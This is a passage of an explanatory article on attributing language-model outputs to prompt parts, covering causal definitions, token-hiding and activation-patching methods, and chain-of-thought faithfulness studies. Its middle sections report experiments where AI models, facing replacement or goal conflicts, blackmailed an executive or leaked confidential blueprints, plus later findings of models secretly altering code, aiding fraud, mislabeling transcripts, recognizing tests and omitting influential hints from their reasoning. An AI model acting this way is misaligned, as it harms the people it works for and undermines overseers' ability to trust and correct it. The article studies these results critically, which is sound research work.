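2. Hide the k tokens with the largest gradients.
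3. Choose one hidden token and one visible token at random, with probabilities based on the gradients, and swap them.
4. Keep the swap if it makes the original response less probable. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets, hiding three tokens per prompt. They divided the probability of the original response after hiding the tokens by its probability under the full prompt, so a lower ratio means that the hidden tokens had more influence. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

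| Prompts | Random tokens | Captum, one token at a time | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| News | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| Mental health counseling | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.710 |

JoPA had the lowest ratio on every dataset and on a second model, Vicuna 7B. But its large advantage on news was unusual. With Vicuna, the ratios for news were 0.317 for JoPA and 0.376 for Captum. Joint search therefore helps, but for most of these prompts, the tokens found using single-token scores had nearly as much influence.

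JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum took 19 to 30 minutes. This gap probably overstates JoPA's advantage, since leave-one-out needs only one forward pass per token when it scores a recorded response.

JoPA's starting point comes from gradients, which measure each token's effect with the rest of the prompt in place. It can therefore miss parts of the prompt that substitute for each other, as leave-one-out does. The swaps have to correct this, but they may fail if a fact appears three times, because hiding one or two copies barely changes the response and so does little to guide the search toward hiding all three.

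JoPA also returns only one set, of a fixed size k. With k = 2 and the refund rate as the outcome, it would select {B, C} from the full refund prompt, because hiding that pair lowers the rate to 4%, while hiding {A, C} lowers it to 6%. The result would not show that hiding either pair stops the refunds. With k = 3, it would select all three factors, although hiding either pair is enough. Investigators can address this by trying several values of k, keeping every set that works and checking whether each factor in it is needed.

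### INUS conditions

Philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as a cause in such cases. In 1965, J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is typically an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient. A short circuit can cause a house fire in this sense. It would not have burned the house down without flammable material nearby, and the house could have burned down in other ways.

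The instruction to please customers is an INUS condition for refunds. It is an insufficient but necessary part of {A, B}, which is sufficient but unnecessary because the policy line also produces refunds. Every member of a minimal sufficient set with two or more members is an INUS condition if another minimal sufficient set exists.

Mackie also required that a factor be counted as the cause of a particular event only if no sufficient condition without that factor was present. By this test, no factor in the full refund prompt counts as a cause. A and B fail because the policy line (C) was present and sufficient without them, and C fails because A and B were present and together sufficient without it.

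Wright's NESS test, from legal theory, avoids that result. It counts a factor as a cause if the factor is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. All three refund factors meet this requirement. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) identifies conditions under which a version of the test agrees with Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation.

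### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl describe a situation with variables and equations that determine their values. Their original 2001 definition extends the but-for test so that a factor can count as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other variables. In the full refund prompt, the refund does not depend on A. It would if the policy line were missing, because the rate would be 88% with A and 6% without it. A is therefore a cause, and so are B and C. Another condition is meant to exclude changes that make a factor falsely appear to be a cause.

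That condition turned out to be too weak. In an example that Halpern discusses, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. This is the same rule as for the refunds, (A and B) or C. Suppose that A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. Under the original definition, A is still a cause of the death, because the death would depend on A if B had shot and C had not.

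The corresponding refund prompt contains the instruction and the policy line but no defect report. Under the original definition, the instruction is a cause of the refund, even though the combination it belongs to is incomplete. Halpern and Pearl fixed this in 2005 by strengthening the extra condition.

Halpern's modified definition of 2015 is simpler. It lets an investigator hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under this definition, no single factor in the full refund prompt is a cause. Removing A and C together prevents the refund, as does removing B and C, so each pair is a cause, and A, B and C are only parts of causes.

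| Definition | Causes when A, B and C are present | Causes when only A and C are present |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | None | C |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | A, B, C | A, C |
| Updated Halpern-Pearl (2005) | A, B, C | C |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl (2015) | {A, C}, {B, C} | C |

For the full prompt, the original definition gives the members of the minimal sufficient sets, and the modified definition gives the minimal removal sets. Which definition to use depends partly on the question. Someone who wants to know which factors could have contributed to a refund needs the original definition, while someone who wants to prevent refunds needs the modified one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that one definition is right, and argues only that a definition can be useful.

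Both definitions can also handle cases in which one cause produces the effect before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. A causal model that includes only the two throws does not distinguish between them. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle makes Suzy's throw the only cause, because if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw. Making the same distinction for a language model would require evidence of what happened between the prompt and the output, which a table of refund rates does not contain.

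### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. If a factor is a cause, they find the smallest number of other changes, k, after which the outcome would depend on that factor. Its degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

A factor that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1, because changing any one of them would reverse the result. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

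In the full refund prompt, each factor has a responsibility of 1/2. If the policy line is removed, the refund depends on both A and B. If A is removed, it depends on the policy line. If adding a factor never prevents the outcome, a factor's degree of responsibility in the full prompt is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal removal set that contains it.

The three values can add up to 1.5 because, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains, the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability. It is not a share of the effect either. The policy line has a much larger Shapley value than A or B, but the degree of responsibility depends only on the edits that someone would have to make.

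Responsibility is useful for measuring how well a prompt withstands lost text. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use for computer systems, where a low value means that the system can keep working after several components fail. If a safety rule appears three times in a prompt and any one copy is enough, each copy has a responsibility of 1/3, and the rule still works if any two are lost. This redundancy helps a developer who wants to preserve a behavior, but it makes the behavior harder to remove.

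### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether two factors would lead AI models to act against the companies using them. A model played an email agent called Alex at a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, the emails revealed an executive's affair, which the model could use as leverage. In the espionage scenario, someone claiming to represent a competitor asked for confidential blueprints.

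One factor was a threat that a new model would replace Alex that day. The other was a goal conflict, in which the system prompt told Alex to serve American interests while the company was moving toward a global strategy. The researchers tested 16 models with 100 runs per condition. With neither factor, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. These are the results for five of the models:

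| Model | Blackmail, both factors | Blackmail, threat only | Espionage, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

Anthropic concluded that either a threat to the model or a goal conflict was sufficient to trigger harmful behavior. That is true of some models if harmful behavior includes both blackmail and espionage. But the main results test the threat alone on blackmail and the goal conflict alone on espionage, so they don't show that each factor alone is enough for blackmail. The two factors give the same output under this broad definition, but might not under a narrower one.

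Calling a condition "sufficient" also assumes the rest of the scenario. The emails implied that honest persuasion had failed, that nobody could overrule the executive in time, and that his likely successors shared his views. The researchers added these details to make blackmail seem like the only way for Alex to protect its goals. In Mackie's terms, the threat was an INUS condition, because it was part of a larger combination that produced the blackmail. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the prompts to raise the rate of harmful behavior in Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, so the results for those models may be circular.

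Even within one model, whether a goal conflict was enough to produce espionage also depended on the goal. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals that conflicted with the company's, its espionage rate ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for promoting individual autonomy.

### The same test on smaller models

*Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* repeated the blackmail scenario on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all four combinations on the three models below, with 100 runs of each:

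| Factors present | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 28% | 18% | 3% |

The study describes the need for both factors as "universal". The evidence is strong for Gemma and Ministral but weak for Llama, where a difference of 3 cases in 100 versus none would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Even in Gemma, the two factors together are not sufficient at a 50% threshold. Adding three lines that permitted any strategy, including using personal information, raised the rates to 61% for Gemma and 68% for Ministral. That larger combination passes the threshold, but we can't tell whether it is minimal without testing the permissive lines alone.

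The pattern does not hold for all models. In follow-up tests, the threat alone led DeepSeek Chat to blackmail in 24% of runs, compared with 72% when both factors were present. The researchers thought this reflected a different mechanism from the one in the smaller models.

A difference in starting rates could also explain it. Suppose that in two models a goal conflict multiplies the odds of blackmail by 40 and a threat multiplies them by 100, with no interaction in log-odds. The models differ only in how often they blackmail with neither factor:

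| Factors present | Model with a low starting rate | Model with a higher starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01% | 1% |
| Goal conflict only | 0.4% | 29% |
| Threat only | 1% | 50% |
| Both | 29% | 98% |

With 100 runs per condition, the first model would look much like Gemma, and an investigator might conclude that blackmail requires both factors. In the second model, the threat alone reaches the 50% threshold. The two models have different minimal sufficient sets even though the factors have the same effects on the odds. It would take thousands of runs to distinguish this from a true difference in mechanism, because the single-factor rates in the first model are so low.

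Whether a threat is enough to cause blackmail depends on the model, and so does whether a remedy works. Removing the goal conflict lowered GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 80% to zero, but Claude Opus 4's only from 96% to 86%. A developer would therefore need to test the remedy on the model they plan to use.

### Newer models

Many later models rarely or never blackmail in this scenario. In the follow-up tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had blackmail rates of 0% or 1% under every set of instructions, including the permissive lines. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rate of 99%. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reports a perfect score on its evaluation for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

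A rate of zero shows that the tested combinations are no longer sufficient to produce the output, but other combinations may be. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero by training it on artificial scenarios similar to the test. The model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test, so its results may not carry over to situations it believes are real.

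Some relevant factors may also have been the same in every version of the blackmail scenario. In a different test about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The AI in the blackmail scenario was always called Alex, so comparing the four versions could not have shown whether the name mattered.

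Broader searches have found other harmful behavior in newer models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe simulations in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabeled transcripts to influence later results, and coached people to disclose confidential information. They warn against ranking models by the rates of these behaviors, because they tailored many scenarios to the models they were testing at the time. A low rate for another model may mean only that they did not find the combination that triggers the behavior in it.

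## Telling which route the model took

A list of sufficient sets shows which parts of the prompt could have produced an output, but not which ones the model used. When a refund prompt contains the policy line, the instruction to please customers and the defect report, the assistant may have relied on the policy, on the other two, or on all three. Removing a part doesn't show which route the model took, because a model that loses one route can take another. Researchers have therefore looked at what the model had learned before it saw the prompt, what it writes about its reasoning, and its internal computation.

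### Knowledge the model already had

A model can answer without using the documents in its prompt. Suppose a retrieved document says that ethanol boils at 78 °C, and the model gives that figure. If the answer stays the same when the document is removed, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have taken the figure from the document but been able to recall it from training once the document was gone. A removal test gives the document a score near zero in both cases.

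Changing the figure to 88 °C is more informative. If the model then answers 88, it uses the document, at least when the document contradicts its memory. If it still answers 78, it may not have used the document, or it may have processed the new figure but overridden it with the one from memory. Neither result proves how the model used the original document, which agreed with its memory.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, a July 2026 study by Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, tests how in-weight knowledge affects attribution scores. An attribution method first ranks the passages in a prompt. The researchers then measure the model's accuracy under four conditions: with no passages, with all of them, with the top-ranked ones removed, and with only the top-ranked ones. Two scores follow from these accuracies:

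sufficiency = (top only − none) / (all − none)

necessity = (all − top removed) / (all − none)

Each score is a share of the accuracy gained from the full set of passages. The study combines the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which is low if either score is low.

The same formulas apply to refund rates, which all three factors together raise by 93 points. The policy line has a sufficiency of (90 − 2) / 93 = 0.95 and a necessity of (95 − 88) / 93 = 0.08. The instruction and the defect report together score 0.92 and 0.05. These scores show that there are two routes, but not which one the assistant takes when both are available.

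To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues compared them before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material. Their dataset contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with three relevant passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. Without passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen 3 8B.

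They tested four attribution methods. ContextCite fits its scores to random removals, and AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out. TracLLM splits the text into smaller and smaller groups of passages, keeping the groups that have the most influence alone or when removed. TokenShapley instead compares the model's internal state at each word of the answer with its states at the words of the passages. These are the results for Qwen 3 8B when each method selects three passages:

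| Method | Sufficiency before fine-tuning | Necessity before fine-tuning | Agreement of rankings before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| AttriBoT | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| TokenShapley | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

TracLLM had the highest combined score in seven of nine pairings of model and number of selected passages. But with Llama 3 8B, the scores are too coarse to rank the methods reliably. For three of the four methods, every sufficiency and necessity score is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the six passages together added only about eight correct answers.

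The last column uses a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top-ranked passages. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the three models. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so some rankings after fine-tuning were almost unrelated to the earlier ones. The study did not include a model fine-tuned on unrelated facts, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the new knowledge rather than from noise or fine-tuning in general.

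Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also shifted downward after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. Trinh and colleagues consider such shifts a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has learned the same facts. That standard is too strict for methods meant to measure the effect of removing text, because a low score is correct when removing the passage would no longer affect the answer much.

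The researchers also tried to use the scores to label each passage's contribution as coming from the prompt or from memory, treating a low score as a sign of memory. The labels were right about half the time, as random guesses would be, and the best result was 52%. Changing the cutoff between high and low scores didn't help. This is unsurprising, because a model that has learned the answer needs neither kind of passage.

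Tracing a prediction to knowledge stored in the model's weights has not solved the problem either. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) compares two ways to do this, one that finds influential training examples and one that finds influential neurons. The two methods gave different explanations of the same predictions. Removing most of the neurons in the layers that earlier work treated as the main store of knowledge did not significantly change the predictions. Fine-tuning on the supposedly influential examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on the same number of random ones.

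### Planting a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the easiest way to guess which route they took. Hint experiments test how far to trust it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
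4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models were swayed by suggested answers and by patterns in worked examples, but never mentioned these influences in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

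Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, according to a Claude model acting as judge. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two disagreed much more about some hints than others:

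| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The keyword search counted any reference to what the professor believed, whereas the Claude judge decided whether the reasoning depended on it. These measures differ because a model can mention a professor's opinion and then give other grounds for the same answer.

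DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge applied a broader standard. A rate from one study therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, so some switches may be due to chance. With the hint about an earlier answer, there were only 650 switches in about 6,000 attempts. If repeating a question changed 10% of the answers, spread evenly over the three other options, about 200 of those switches would have nothing to do with the hint. The reasoning couldn't truthfully acknowledge the hint in those cases, so counting them would understate how often it acknowledges a hint that did change the answer.

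Later experiments reduce this problem. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions the model answers correctly without a hint, and makes them open-ended so a random guess is unlikely to match the suggestion. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) samples each question many times and measures how far the hint shifts the distribution of answers. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) subtracts the rate at which a model picks the suggested answer when there is no hint.

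Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. When they had to calculate the answer a hint suggested, most rarely followed the hint without mentioning it. A cause is therefore more likely to leave a trace in the reasoning if the model needs several steps to act on it. The experiment can't show whether the models were unable to decode the harder hints or could decode them but didn't follow them.

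The final answer contains much less evidence than the reasoning before it. Searching only for keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, so those that gave no explanation may have been following instructions. Either way, anyone who sees only the reply to a customer has a poor basis for judging what caused it.

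Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions instead. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and justifies it with different reasoning each time. The study found such problems even in models trained to reason at length, though less often.

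The hint experiments all leave out the hardest case, in which the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway. The answer then has two sufficient causes and stays the same with or without the hint, which is why the experiments use hints toward wrong answers. The full refund prompt also has two sufficient causes, the policy and the defect. If the assistant's reasoning cites the policy and never mentions the defect, that is some evidence that it relied on the policy. But acknowledgment rates from the hint experiments don't show how strong that evidence is, because they come from cases where only the hint led to the answer.

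### When the reasoning leaves out the hint

An unmentioned hint does not make the written reasoning irrelevant to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated two routes by which a hint can act. It can influence the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. They measured each route by combining a question from one run with reasoning from another:

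direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer a probability of 10% with the original question and reasoning, 30% after adding only the hint, and 60% after substituting only the reasoning that the hint produced. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50, so most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning.

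With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. A hint that stated the answer in data attached to the question acted mainly directly, while black squares marking the suggested option acted mainly through the reasoning.

These measurements distinguish whether the hint affected the answer through the written reasoning or by bypassing it, which a search for the word "professor" can't do. But they don't show that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. If a model settles on an answer because of the hint, then writes a justification that ends by naming the answer, that text will still have an indirect effect when copied into another run. *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples the reasoning from different points, which can show whether the hint changes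 the opening, sways the answer late, or adds a small bias throughout.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, it is often just incomplete, because a short text can't list every influence. When they sampled the reasoning repeatedly, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model. This is weaker support than it seems, because if each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. A person reading a single response would still usually see no mention.

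Their judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it flagged as mentioning the hint actually did, and it flagged only 31% of the texts that mentioned it. They repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, so the main argument doesn't depend on the judge.

### Comparing explanations with measured effects

A planted hint tests one known cause, whereas Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared a model's explanations with the measured effects of everything in the question that might matter. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better of two candidates for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character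 but never gender.

The method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions in which one concept is changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times.
3. The researchers calculate each concept's causal effect from the change in the answers, and its explanation-implied effect from how often the explanations cite it.
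4. They calculate the correlation between the two sets of effects. A value near 1 means that the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter.

The causal effect is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

effect = Σ P(answer | changed question) × log [P(answer | changed question) / P(answer | original question)]

If a concept has several alternative values, the method averages the effect over them. In the nursing example, swapping the genders changes the probabilities from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%:

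0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42

An effect of zero would mean that the swap changed nothing. Gender therefore has a large causal effect and an explanation-implied effect of zero.

Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts across questions. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The intervals around these estimates overlap heavily, so the data don't establish that GPT-3.5 was the most faithful. On 30 medical questions, the correlations were lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 in the same order.

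One question in the study by Matton and colleagues described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of what the men were doing. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. They suggest that training to avoid harmful answers made the model cautious about social groups. The model could have answered "undetermined" because of the ambiguity or because of that caution, and the edit showed that the ambiguity alone was not enough to explain the answer.

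The method changes one concept at a time, so it has the same weakness as leave-one-out when causes can substitute for each other. With the full refund prompt, an assistant that truthfully cited the policy would seem to exaggerate the policy's importance. Matton and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with correlated concepts and suggest changing several together.

Experimenters also have to choose whether other facts should change along with the edited one. Matton and colleagues hold them fixed. *LIBERTy* (2026) generates its texts from an explicit causal model, so changing one concept also changes those that depend on it. Letting other facts change is better for asking what would follow if a fact about a person were different, while holding them fixed is better for asking which words in the prompt affected the answer.

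### Different internal states behind the same answer

Someone with access to the model's internal calculations can look for the route in them. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The final hidden state at the prompt's last token determines the probabilities for the next token. If two prompts led to the same answer for different reasons, their hidden states should differ.

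A difference in hidden states doesn't help show which route the model took, because almost any two prompts have different hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the usual design of language model. For any two prompts, the distance between the final states is a smooth function of the model's parameters, of a type that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of being in it. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different states. It also proves that ordinary training doesn't move a model onto the thin set.

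They then compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pair in any model. Someone could deliberately build an exception, for example by giving two words identical internal codes. The proof doesn't cover models whose parameters have been rounded to fewer digits, but the rounded models they tested had no matching states either.

The hidden states contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt. An algorithm recovered 100 out of 100 short prompts without an error from a small model's hidden states at every position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the prompt can still be hard to compute in some cases, even though the proof shows it is unique.

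For attribution, the result is mainly a reason not to treat a changed hidden state as evidence that part of the prompt affected the answer. Adding a comma to the refund prompt changes the hidden state, and so does adding a document that has no effect on the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the model retains this information, but they didn't show that it affects the output. Finding out what effect it has requires changing the internal state and seeing how the output changes.

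### Exchanging activations between prompts

Activation patching is a counterfactual test inside the model. An activation is the output of one component, such as a neuron. The investigator runs the model on one prompt and records a component's activation. The investigator then runs the model on a matched second prompt, replaces that component's activation with the recorded one, and makes no other change. If the output moves toward the first prompt's output, the component carries some of the difference between the two prompts.

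*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs that were identical except that one was true and the other false. In each model, the paper identified one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Exchanging those neurons' activations reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict by 53% to 57%. The rest of the preference must have depended on other components.

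A similar experiment could compare refund prompts with and without the policy line. Suppose one component responds only to the policy and another only to the defect report. The investigator could run the full prompt and replace each component's activation in turn to see whether the information it carries affects the refund. If the two routes meet at a single component that represents a decision to refund, replacing that component's activation will change the output but won't show which route led to the decision. The test can therefore distinguish the two causes only at components before the routes meet.

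### Instructions and examples

Researchers have directly tested whether two prompts that ask for the same thing lead to the same internal process. A prompt can tell a model to give the capital of each country, or it can list examples, such as Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago, and leave the model to infer the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods on about 50 simple tasks.

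For each method, the researchers identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most to correct answers. They averaged each head's output over successful prompts for a task, then summed the averages to get a list of numbers called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's calculations can make the model perform the task without any instruction or example. Vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so they captured something that causes the model to perform the task.

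The two sets of 20 heads shared 7 heads in models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in models with 8 billion, so most of the important heads were specific to one kind of prompt. But two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap isn't due to chance. The evidence supports Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that there are two partly separate processes.

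Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues also note that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists.

These results help explain why instructions and examples can replace each other in a prompt yet still be distinct causes. They don't show which one a model uses when a prompt contains both. Finding out would require an exchange experiment on the combined prompt, replacing the activations of the instruction-specific heads and then those of the example-specific heads.

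### Compensation inside the model

Ablating a component inside a model has the same problem as removing text, because other components may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer during factual recall caused another to have a larger effect. Ablation can therefore understate the importance of the disabled component and overstate that of its substitute, which may have done little in the intact model.

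Ahmad and colleagues argue that the substitute is usually not a backup that switches on. In their account, it was already working against the main signal, and the ablation merely releases that opposition. To test this, they varied the signal in steps instead of only removing it. They set the activation of the main neurons to:

activation = average of the two prompts' activations − (λ / 2) × (other prompt's activation − own activation)

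A λ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the true and false statements, and −1 exchanges the two activations. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

Suppose a component's own part is 1 and γ is −3. Its contribution is 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, which works against the correct verdict, and 1 when the signal is removed. Someone who compared only these two runs might conclude that the component had started compensating for the removal, although it followed the same rule in both.

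A straight line fitted the measurements better than the pattern expected of a backup that switches on, which would stay flat until the signal fell below some level, then rise. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. They also chose the components because of their connection with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for the whole model or for more complex tasks than judging a statement.

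If this account is right, a component's larger contribution after an ablation is not evidence that the original answer came through it. In the invented example, the component made the correct verdict less likely in the original run and more likely only after the ablation. To find out which route the model took, an investigator should therefore measure a component's contribution while the rest of the model is intact, then use ablations to find out what could have replaced it.

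## Explaining one particular output

A customer asked for a refund on Tuesday and got one. The prompt contained the instruction to please customers (A), the defect report (B) and the policy line (C). The company wants to know whether this customer would have got the refund without C. It knows that the refund rate is 95% with C and 88% without it, but those rates are averages over many runs and don't establish what would have happened in this one.

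Imagine 100 runs of the full prompt, each paired with the run that would have happened in its place if the policy line had been missing. A refund occurs in 95 of the actual runs and 88 of the imagined ones. The rates don't show how the runs pair up, and both of these extremes fit them:

| | Refund either way | Refund only with C | Refund only without C | No refund either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
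| C matters as little as possible | 88 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| C matters as much as possible | 83 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

At least 7 and at most 12 of the 95 refunds depended on the policy line. More runs would make the two rates more precise but would not determine the exact number, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the line.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have happened without a factor, given that both the factor and the event did occur. If the outcome has rate p with the factor and rate q without it:

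max(0, 1 − q/p) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

No method can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. The bounds are also valid only if the factor's presence is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. An experiment ensures this because the investigator decides which runs contain the factor. It may not be true in records of past conversations, since customers who report defects may differ from other customers in ways that also affect refunds.

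In the full prompt, the bounds for the policy line are 1 − 0.88/0.95 = 7% and 0.12/0.95 = 13%, so the refund would probably have happened without it. When the prompt contains the defect report but not the policy line, the refund rate is 88% with the instruction to please customers and 6% without it. The bounds for the instruction are then 93% and 100%, so a refund in that case almost certainly depended on the instruction.

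Many comparisons give only wide bounds. If a line raises the refund rate from 50% to 60%, the probability that a particular refund made with the line present would not have happened without it is between 17% and 83%. Measuring the two rates more precisely does not narrow this range.

According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk of harm. When p is more than twice q, the probability of necessity must be above 50%, so the harm more likely than not depended on the exposure. But the probability of necessity can also be above 50% without a doubling. If the line raised the chance of a refund from 50% to 60%, it could still have been necessary for most of the refunds.

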